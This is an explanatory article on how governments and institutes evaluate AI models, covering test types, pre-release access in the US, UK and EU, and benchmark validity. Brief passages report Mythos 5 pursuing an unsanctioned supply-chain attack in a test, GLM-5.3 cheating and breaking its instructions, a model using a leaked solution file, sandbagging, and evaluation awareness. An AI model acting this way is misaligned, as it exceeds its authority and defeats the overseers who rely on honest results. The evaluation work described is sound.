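# Evaluating AI models before and after release: how governments and institutes test capabilities and safety

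## What model evaluations are and who carries them out

A model evaluation is a planned test that gives evidence about a specific question, such as whether an AI model can find flaws in software or whether it refuses to help someone build a weapon. Most of the models tested are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Developers, government institutes and independent groups all carry out evaluations. The results inform decisions about releasing a model, buying it or adding protections to it.

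### One test, from question to score

On 16 June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Z.ai said its coding ability was roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two models from the US company Anthropic. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, then ran its own tests and reported a less favourable result in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

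CAISI wanted to know, among other things, how well the model does software engineering. Testers call the ability or behaviour they mean to measure the construct, to distinguish it from the score they obtain. CAISI used benchmarks to measure this ability. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which testers can give to many models in the same way. CAISI wrote one of the benchmarks, PortBench, and keeps it private. In each item, or single task, the model has to rebuild a working command-line tool in a different programming language.

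A model cannot do that in one reply, so CAISI ran GLM-5.2 inside a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated steps so that it can work as an agent. The scaffold came with Inspect, an open-source testing program from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The model reasons about the next step, calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats the process until it finishes or uses up its budget, which CAISI set at one million weighted tokens. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and CAISI gives far more weight to those the model writes.

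An evaluation also needs a grader, which is the program, model or person that decides whether an answer counts as correct. PortBench's grader is a program that runs the rebuilt tool on test cases the model never saw, and the score is the percentage of cases the tool passes. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, plus or minus 4.5 points, while Opus 4.8 scored 60.7% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on PortBench than Opus 4.6, an older Claude model, which is hard to reconcile with Z.ai's description.

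On SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of real faults in open-source software, the gap to Opus 4.8 was narrower, at 75.3% against 87.1%. One possible reason is contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data. Private benchmarks are much less exposed to this. The scores alone don't show whether contamination is the cause, because the two benchmarks test different kinds of work and CAISI allowed only half the token budget on the public one. Validity, the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it, is also a concern, since rebuilding command-line tools is only a small part of what software engineers do. Some benchmarks have reached saturation, meaning that the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. All five models in CAISI's comparison, for example, scored between 97% and 100% on a set of thirty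 competition mathematics problems.

The prompt also affects scores. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and without it GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5 to 10%. Elicitation is the practice of adjusting prompts, tools, settings and computing budget so that a test shows what a model can do.

Each run produces a transcript, the full record of what the model read, wrote and did. Testers need it because a score can mislead. *Best Practice*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's July 2026 guide for outside testers, gives the example of a model that finds a solution file left in the test environment. The grader marks the answer correct, and only the transcript shows where the answer came from.

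### Five kinds of test

PortBench is a capability test, which measures what a model can do. Testers want protective measures disabled for such tests, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. CAISI therefore tested versions of the US models in which the developers had switched off the system-level safeguards, the filters around a model.

Safeguard tests measure how well refusals, filters and other safeguards stop users from getting dangerous help, so testers leave the filters on. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 thirty openly malicious hacking requests, and the model refused most of them. CAISI then gave it ten tasks in which an agent develops a working attack on a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.2 never refused during these tasks, which ran for as many as 300 turns. The thirty requests alone would have given far too favourable a picture of the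 safeguards. The ten tasks come from ExploitBench, which CAISI also uses to measure capability, so the type of test depends on the question and the set-up rather than the tasks.

Propensity is what a model tends to do when it has several options. A model may be able to deceive its users but rarely do so, or it may do harm that nobody asked for. In October 2026, UK AISI published an investigation of a case in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other people's systems depend on) during one of the institute's own cyber tests. Propensity is hard to measure because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and the Network's guide warns that a model can have it without putting it into words.

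An uplift study measures how much access to a model improves people's performance on a task, usually by comparing them with a group that has only existing tools such as internet search. A capable model may give little uplift if its users cannot ask it good questions, or if they would have succeeded without it. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a 2024 paper by the UK institute AISI, calls human studies important for interpreting every other kind of test, but too slow to cover every domain of concern.

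The remaining kind of evaluation tests reliability in use, which is easy to confuse with capability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) shows the difference. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had ten attempts at a simulated break-in to a company network, a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed the chain once, while the two best models in earlier tests had completed it six and seven times out of ten. One success is enough to concern someone worried about attackers, because it shows that the model can do the task and attackers can keep trying. A firm thinking of handing routine work to an agent would conclude from the same result that the model is too unreliable.

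These kinds of evaluation partly overlap. CAISI also tests whether an agent working through a simulated mailbox obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in an email. It classifies this as "agent security", though it could also be called a test of safeguards or of reliability.

### When testers run them

The later a test comes in a model's life, the less anyone can do about a bad result.

| Point in the model's life | What people can still change |
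|---|---|
| During training | The developer can alter the data or the method, pause the run or abandon it |
| Before internal use | The developer can retrain, limit which staff get the model, and withhold tools or internet access |
| Before release | The developer can strengthen refusals and filters, narrow the launch or delay it |
| At procurement | The buyer can pick another model, restrict its uses or set contract terms, but usually has to take the model as it is |
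| After release | The developer of a hosted model can tighten filters, close accounts or withdraw it; nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded |
| After an update | The developer can hold back the update or reverse it |

Early public testing concentrated on the weeks around release, but this has begun to change. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes risks as now emerging earlier, during development. A model that works as an agent inside its developer's systems can cause problems there before any customer uses it, which is the reason for testing before internal use.

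The difficulty with testing before release is time. In 2024, UK AISI estimated that a light round of automated tests would take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, and that a deep round with expert attackers and perhaps an uplift study would take several weeks. It planned to start with the light round and go deeper only where the results were concerning. It said it was an open question whether the light tests miss things that the deep ones would catch.

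Testing during procurement is newer. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, lists an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation when agencies buy AI through a shared service called USAi.

Open-weight models leave less time for evaluations to influence a release. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model's release, by which time anyone who wanted the weights could already have downloaded them. By contrast, Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July but planned to publish the weights later, by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI posted their first results on 23 July, when Moonshot could in principle still have withheld the weights.

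A developer may update a model by releasing a new version, adding web search, lengthening the text it can take in at once, or letting customers train it further. UK AISI also counts it as an update when outsiders publish a better scaffold or a new way around the safeguards, which makes the old test result out of date even though the model has not changed.

### Why outsiders test, and who they are

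Developers have the earliest access to a model and know the most about how they trained it. Many have also committed to testing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published policies on severe risks, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The original 2024 edition found that every policy it studied used capability thresholds, such as a model's potential to help develop biological weapons.

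Developers have an interest in the results of their own evaluations. A high coding score helps sell a model, while a high score on a test of help with weapons may delay its launch. In extreme cases, a model deliberately underperforms on a test, or its developer makes it do so, which is known as sandbagging. More commonly, developers publish no results in some areas. Z.ai, for example, published coding results for GLM-5.2 but, according to CAISI, none for cyber capability, agent security or safeguards. An outside tester can check a company's claims and examine areas the company did not.

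The other reason is expertise. Governments hold sensitive information about how particular groups operate, which a tester may need to judge whether a model's answer would really help an attacker. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies work closely with UK AISI, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Even so, UK AISI wrote in 2024 that the science of evaluation was too young for anyone to declare a system safe based on it.

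**UK AISI** opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is a directorate of the Department of Science, Innovation, and Technology. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, with a stronger emphasis on national security and crime. It tests models before and after release and passes its findings to the developers. It cannot compel a company to hand over a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), so it depends on companies' goodwill. Since October 2026 it has also been working towards best practice for developers, though it says it does not seek to impose requirements.

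The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (**CAISI**) began as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under its current name in June 2025, dropping the word "safety". CAISI describes its remit as making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluating demonstrable risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors, and represents US interests against what it regards as burdensome foreign regulation.

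On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the language of federal agencies (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). That autumn CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The order gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026), so a NIST draft on "SI-driven uplift" is about uplift from the same models that are generally called AI. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts find the term more of an aspiration than a description.

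The US centre is small, and its independence is in dispute. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reports that it has no permanent leader. Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings could be softened to suit the industry, while others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. The story also says that the centre had stopped publishing its research, although NIST has since put the uplift draft out for comment until February 2027.

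A government tester can also have interests of its own. CAISI's remit includes US dominance of international standards, and its best-known public evaluations compare Chinese models with American ones. When it evaluated GLM-5.2, it reproduced two of Z.ai's own scores to show that it was running the model properly. But outsiders cannot repeat the PortBench test, because the benchmark is kept secret to prevent contamination.

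**The EU AI Office**, part of the European Commission, oversees the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. Unlike the British and American bodies, it works under a statute that lets the Commission demand information from developers and evaluate models itself. Under the Code of Practice that accompanies the Act, developers should show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible.

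**The Network** links public bodies of this kind. Its ten members are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya, France and the European Union. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and later gave it its longer name and a narrower focus on the science of measurement. The members run joint exercises. They also met in Seoul in 2026, where they marked the completion of their first best-practice guide (AISI, 2026).

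**Independent groups** work alongside the governments. METR, a US non-profit, specialises in measuring how much AI agents can do on their own, and the Network's guide refers testers to its protocol for agent evaluations. Irregular, a security firm, tested Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, after its release. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model succeeded at multistage attacks and, in separate tests, broke its instructions. Independent groups can test a model without permission once its weights are public, but anyone who wants to test a closed model before release has to get access from the developer.

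## Getting access to a model before release

A closed model runs on its developer's computers, so before release an outsider can test only what the developer provides. The United States, Britain and the European Union differ on what, if anything, a developer has to provide.

### What testers need

A tester who has only the public interface, the chat window or API that customers use, can find out how the product behaves but not why it refuses a request. Other kinds of access let testers answer different questions.

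| Access | What a tester can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product responds to users, and whether its safeguards stop the attacks the tester tried | Whether a refusal conceals an ability |
| Version without safeguards | What the model can do when it does not refuse | What it could do after further training |
| Visible reasoning | Some of the steps that led to an answer, including signs that the model recognised the test | Anything the model does not write out |
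| Fine-tuning (extra training on a small set of examples) | Whether a little training brings out new abilities or removes refusals | How the model produces its answers internally |
| Weights | What a thief could do with the model, and how its internal activity relates to its answers | How people use it in practice |
| Developer's own logs | How the model has behaved in real work inside the company | How it behaves in settings the company has not tried |

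In its 2024 paper on early lessons, AISI asked developers for both the version of each model they intend to release and a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions without the usual refusals. Comparing the two lets evaluators distinguish the model's ability from the effect of its safeguards. Suppose the release version gives useful answers to 5 out of 100 questions about making a toxin, and the helpful-only version to 60. The model then has considerable ability, and the risk depends on how well its safeguards withstand attack. If the helpful-only version also managed only 5, the model would add little risk on those questions even without safeguards.

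AISI also wanted to fine-tune models and to switch the filters around them on and off. It asked for regular technical discussions with the developer's evaluators about the planned safeguards, how best to draw out the model's abilities, and the company's internal results, which AISI could use to calibrate its own.

Developers and testers both have secrets to protect. AISI wanted guarantees that developers would not log its tests, since a developer that sees the questions could prepare its next model for them. The tester is handling an unreleased commercial product and may learn how to get dangerous help from it. AISI gives its staff access on a need-to-know basis and uses a code name for each main company and each round of testing before release.

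This access is of little use without enough time for testing. AISI planned a light round of automated tests, a standard round with some manual work, and a deeper round that can take several weeks. The light and standard rounds take one to two weeks each, or 14 to 28 days together. The longest window in the current US scheme is 30 days, which leaves 2 to 16 days for the deeper round. AISI saves time by designing its tests and drafting its reports before the model arrives. It has also considered doing most of the work on an earlier "proxy" model, but nobody has settled how similar the two models must be.

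### The United States

American testing began with voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI made the first with the US centre in 2024, giving it access to major new models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, and the government renegotiated the two older agreements at about the same time, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

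On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a second route with the security agencies in charge. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, decides which models qualify.

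The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It lets a developer ask whether a model under development counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. Government access lasts up to 30 days before the model goes to those partners, so the general release may come later still. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models.

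The scheme is narrower than the institutes' work because it covers only cyber capabilities, not a model's potential to help with biological weapons. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the scheme. They need only consult the Commerce Department, which acts through NIST, the agency which houses CAISI.

The scheme may not be entirely voluntary in practice. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called it a voluntary framework with mandatory implications. In the same month, the government placed a binding export control order on Anthropic, and the company pulled its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, as Gold reported for CNN in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. The order barred Anthropic from releasing the models to any foreign national. Anthropic may have withdrawn them altogether because it is hard to screen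 a public product's users by nationality. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

Meanwhile, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI agreed, according to Gold. A developer deciding whether to join voluntary testing would have had both cases in mind.

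The agencies finished the framework by the August deadline, a White House official said in Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). Officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies on 4 August but would not release it publicly, Forlini reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). It applies only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie, so it does not cover open-weight models. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News.

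The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But by early November the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity, had written to the group declining to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders can read the order but do not know what score makes a model "covered" or how officials choose trusted partners.

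Members of Congress have proposed writing testing into law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three main proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. None had become law by 4 December.

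### The United Kingdom

UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by April 2026, according to a parliamentary answer by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. It had no legal power to require companies to provide them. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, companies had agreed to testing before release, but within months MPs were worried by reports that the institute could not get some of the models, according to Computer Weekly.

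The government later accepted that Britain needed a law. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* says it promised to consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models and to put the institute on a statutory footing. In November 2026 Britain still had no such statutory framework. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British AI policy, including the lack of statutory powers for model access, of safety evidence before release, and of any power to halt deployment.

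On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law to slow or regulate frontier AI and said that independent testing before release should not be a legal duty. His main reason, Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, was that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models. The promised frontier AI bill therefore lacks his support.

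The government has pursued a narrower power through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. On 19 October it tabled an amendment that would help it find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow. In an opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interprets the amendment much more broadly, as giving the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require them to test their models. Smith says the bill could cover a developer when an energy company or data centre uses its model. That would give the government power over models in use, but it is poorly suited to a model that the developer has not yet shared with anyone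 else.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on every developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. All of them must keep technical documentation, with some exemptions for open models. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. The evaluations must include adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. Developers who sign the accompanying Code of Practice also agree, with some exceptions, to bring in qualified independent evaluators.

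The AI Office can evaluate a model itself when the information a developer has supplied is not enough to judge whether it complies with the Act, or when the Office is investigating systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

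The EU AI Act does not require developers to wait for the AI Office's approval before releasing a model. The Office has powers to investigate, but developers and the evaluators they choose still do most of the testing before release. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect only on 2 August 2026, and it is unclear whether the Office has yet used its power to evaluate one.

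### The dispute over who tests first

In September 2026, the American and British arrangements came into conflict. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to Jones's *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026). On 24 September, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported in Politico that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. Their sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to the Reuters story *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

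*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and justified the order of testing by saying, "Because they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it had not had access to Anthropic's model.

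Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, but it had said in its launch announcement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

The American position has some merit, because a model that finds software flaws will find them in US government systems too, and each additional party that has the model before those flaws are fixed adds some risk. But the US review under the June order measures cyber capabilities, while the British institute also tests for chemical and biological misuse, autonomous behaviour and weak safeguards. The US review therefore does not replace the British tests, and if the institute has to wait until that review is finished, it may have no time left to run its tests before release.

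On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. Reuters received no immediate response from the administration or either company (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The next day Narayan said publicly that UK AISI would keep its early access. The minister was "very confident" of being able to test the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

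### Should access be compulsory?

Reynolds argues for voluntary access on the grounds that Britain has little bargaining power. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, and if a British law made them hold back their models, Britain would lose both the products and the chance to test them. Officials also fear that creating a regulator could cost UK AISI its early access to US tools, according to Guardian reporting that Constantin cites. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The committee adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The events of September support its point about access. They also show the limits of its remedy, since a British statute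 could penalise an American company for withholding a model but could not cancel a White House request.

Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the US. Smith attributes the British delays to regulatory friction. But Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so its 7% must have other causes, which may well explain part of the EU figure too. The comparison suggests that a law on frontier models would delay or prevent some releases, but fewer than the 11% implies.

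Another argument for voluntary testing is that testers can do better work when developers cooperate willingly. A developer can comply with a legal demand by providing only basic access to the model, but the discussions AISI asked for about prompts, tools and internal results need willing staff at the developer. Still, compulsion need not end that cooperation. When the British government promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, it described the purpose as strengthening voluntary collaboration.

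Companies may prefer a law to informal pressure. According to TechCentral.ie, Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, complained that the US still lacks "a statutory, predictable process" for evaluating the security of frontier models, and that a voluntary framework that covers only closed models puts the uncertainty on a handful of companies. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, describes similar criticism from lawmakers, who called the administration's strategy "ad-hoc". A statute could require companies to give access but let the institutes choose the tests and revise them as models change. This would answer much of the usual objection that legislation moves too slowly for a technology that changes every few months.

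### Should the criteria be secret?

Testers have good reasons to keep some things secret. Once test questions are public, they can end up in training data. Realistic tests of whether a model can help with weapons or hacking may also draw on intelligence about particular groups, and detailed results could show attackers which models are worth misusing. AISI wants to share enough for companies to trust its results without revealing its full method.

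The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the secrecy of the American scheme. Under the order, the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. The paper argues that this leaves nobody outside with the expertise to catch errors. It also objects that without published criteria for trusted partners, nobody can properly assess whether a company qualifies for early access, a valuable commercial advantage.

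As a compromise, the federation proposes keeping the benchmarks classified but having federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. Adding an assessor would take up time in an already short window, but the federation considers this manageable because the centres already have the contracts, secure buildings and technical staff, and the agencies would still make the final decision.

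These centres do not depend on AI developers for money, but they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and would appoint them. They would therefore be better able to resist pressure from the companies than from the government. Publishing the partner criteria avoids this problem and would not reveal any test questions, so the case for keeping the criteria secret is much weaker than the case for keeping the benchmarks secret.

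## Deciding what to measure and choosing the tests

Testers often have only a few weeks with a model before release, so they have to choose which questions to answer. Two official guides describe how to do this. CAISI drafted NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks for language models, and took comments on it from January to March 2026. According to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is mainly for technical staff at developers, outside testers and organisations that deploy AI. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on the draft in its July 2026 guide, which focuses on tests that a program or another language model can grade.

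### From a decision to a construct

The first steps in the NIST draft are to define an evaluation's objective and then choose benchmarks that meet it, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The objective depends on the decision the result will inform. The comment gives the example of a company that wants AI to screen job applicants. The company could measure how many of the strong candidates the model finds or how many of the model's picks are good, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The company should use the first measure if it worries most about missing strong candidates, and the second if it worries more about wasting interviews.

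The next step is to define the construct. The Network asks testers to be precise, list what the definition leaves out, and measure any component skills separately.

The question "Can this model carry out a cyber operation?" is too vague to test. A government agency advising on whether a new model needs stronger safeguards could instead ask whether the model, starting from one compromised laptop on a medium-sized company's network, can reach and copy a protected database without human help and within a fixed budget. This narrower question excludes phishing emails and attacks on industrial equipment. It also excludes how much the model would help a human attacker, which takes an uplift study to measure.

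Even the narrower question involves several skills, including finding flaws, writing code to exploit them, moving between machines and keeping track of a plan for hours. A model that fails may lack only one of these. If the agency tests only the whole operation, it won't know which skill is missing, or how close the next version might be to succeeding.

### Three ways to test the same question

Testers have to consider both construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure, and external validity, which is how well its results hold in the real world. The agency could choose among three types of cyber test, which differ in both kinds of validity.

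| Test | What success shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions, such as multiple-choice items about network protocols | The model knows facts that an attacker would need | Whether it can use them |
| Isolated challenges, each with a flaw in a single program | The model can find and exploit flaws of that kind | Whether it can choose targets and combine many steps |
| Long simulated exercises on a mock company network | The model can combine the skills without help | Whether it would succeed on a real network with alert defenders |

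A tester can run thousands of knowledge questions in a day, but they are a poor measure of what the agency wants to know, because someone can know how an attack works without being able to carry it out.

Isolated challenges test the skills directly, but success on them can be a poor guide to performance in a whole operation. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a break-in with 32 steps. If a single failure ended the attempt, a model that completed each step 95% of the time would finish such a break-in only about 19% of the time (0.95 to the power of 32). At 99% per step, it would finish about 72% of the time. A real agent can often retry a failed step, which may improve its chances, but an early mistake may also alert a defender or lead to a dead end. Testers have to run the whole exercise to find out which effect is stronger.

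The long exercise therefore has the best construct validity of the three. Its external validity is still limited, since the testers built the network and know that someone can break into it. If nobody is defending the network, an attack that a real company would notice can still succeed. Repeating the exercise doesn't solve this, because ten attempts on one mock network show how often the model breaks into that network but give very little evidence about others.

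With two weeks, the agency could reasonably use the questions and isolated challenges to find weak skills, but spend most of its time on several different exercises. It should also treat success and failure differently, because a successful break-in shows that the model has the ability, at least under those conditions, while a failure may only mean that the testers gave it poor tools or too small a budget.

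### Checking a benchmark before using it

Most outside testers use benchmarks that others have built. The Network suggests starting with a survey of the public ones, many of which are included in testing software such as Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. For each benchmark they are considering, testers should write down what its creators say it measures and how well the evidence supports that claim. They should also read some of the test items.

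They then need to decide whether the benchmark measures their construct directly, measures something related, or predicts an outcome they care about. The agency's knowledge questions measure only something related to its construct, so the agency would need further evidence, perhaps from security experts, before drawing conclusions about real attacks.

The difficulty also has to suit the models, since a benchmark that all of them fail is no better for comparing them than a saturated one. A human baseline helps in interpreting the scores, because a score of 10% would be impressive if experts scored 5%.

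The number of items limits how small a difference testers can detect. On a thirty-question benchmark, each question is worth 3.3 percentage points, so two models 3.3 points apart differ by a single answer. Varied items also help, because a quirk that many items share can raise or lower the whole score.

Testers should also consider the risk of contamination. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has launched a programme to reduce this risk by testing models on data they have not seen, starting with models that process both images and text.

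Finally, testers check how much a benchmark costs in computing and staff time. A cheaper one may leave money for repeated runs, but the Network says it is still unclear whether cut-down versions of expensive evaluations count as good practice. Using a benchmark that others have already run also gives testers published scores to compare with their own.

### How good the existing benchmarks are

Many benchmarks would do poorly on these checks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading machine learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. The team narrowed down 46,114 articles using keywords and an AI screening step, and 29 experts reviewed those that remained.

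About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models, and only 53% came with any evidence that they measured what their creators intended.

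Benchmark developers often chose items for convenience. About 12% of the benchmarks took all their items from readily available data, and another 27% took some. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. The questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score doesn't predict how it would handle larger numbers.

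The percentages are less certain than they look, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also left out benchmarks that companies or governments released without publishing at these conferences. CAISI's PortBench may be better or worse than the review's average.

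*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested the validity of 56 benchmarks by running 53 models on them. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank the models in a similar order, and they should agree more with each other than with benchmarks that measure different things.

Many safety benchmarks failed the first part of this test. Benchmarks meant to measure refusal often ranked the models in quite different orders, and so did those meant to measure bias. By contrast, capability benchmarks for reasoning and knowledge ranked the models so similarly that it is unclear whether they measure separate abilities.

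The bias benchmark BBQ shows why testers should read a benchmark's questions. In one question, a man and a woman often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks the man may be biased, or it may reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Developers often publish BBQ accuracy as their only bias result, but a new model's higher score may mean only that it reasons better.

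The scoring method also mattered. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, pairs that used a language model as grader tended to agree more than pairs meant to measure the same concept. The safety benchmarks may still be well made, because "bias" may cover several tendencies that don't go together, a possibility Desai and colleagues allow for. Either way, testers using different refusal benchmarks could rank the same models differently, so it is safer to use several and report them separately.

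Benchmarks for agents are harder to design because testers must also create the agent's tools and environment. The Network's guide leaves out most of this and refers testers to specialist work, including a paper by Zhu and colleagues on building rigorous agent benchmarks. Answer keys can also be wrong, as Princeton University researchers found with τ-bench, which simulates customer service. An agent that was confident and correct could lose marks and so look overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, almost every agent appeared better at predicting its own success.

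### When a benchmark becomes too easy

Desai and colleagues considered a benchmark saturated if the gap between the best model and the middle one was less than 5% on a normalised scale. They dropped four of their 56 benchmarks for this reason.

By early 2025 the best models were scoring above 90% on MMLU, a popular benchmark with questions from many academic subjects, which left little room to measure further improvement. In response, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 much harder questions from nearly 1,000 experts for *Humanity's Last Exam*. One question is how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports.

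Contributors had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it, and the system rejected any question the models could answer. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models could not answer, and human experts then chose the final set.

The first scores were very low. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 2.7%, and its o1 model, the best tested on the full set, got 8.0%. This was partly by design, since the creators had removed the questions that models could answer. Small differences between scores this close to zero also meant little, because a few lucky guesses could change the models' ranking.

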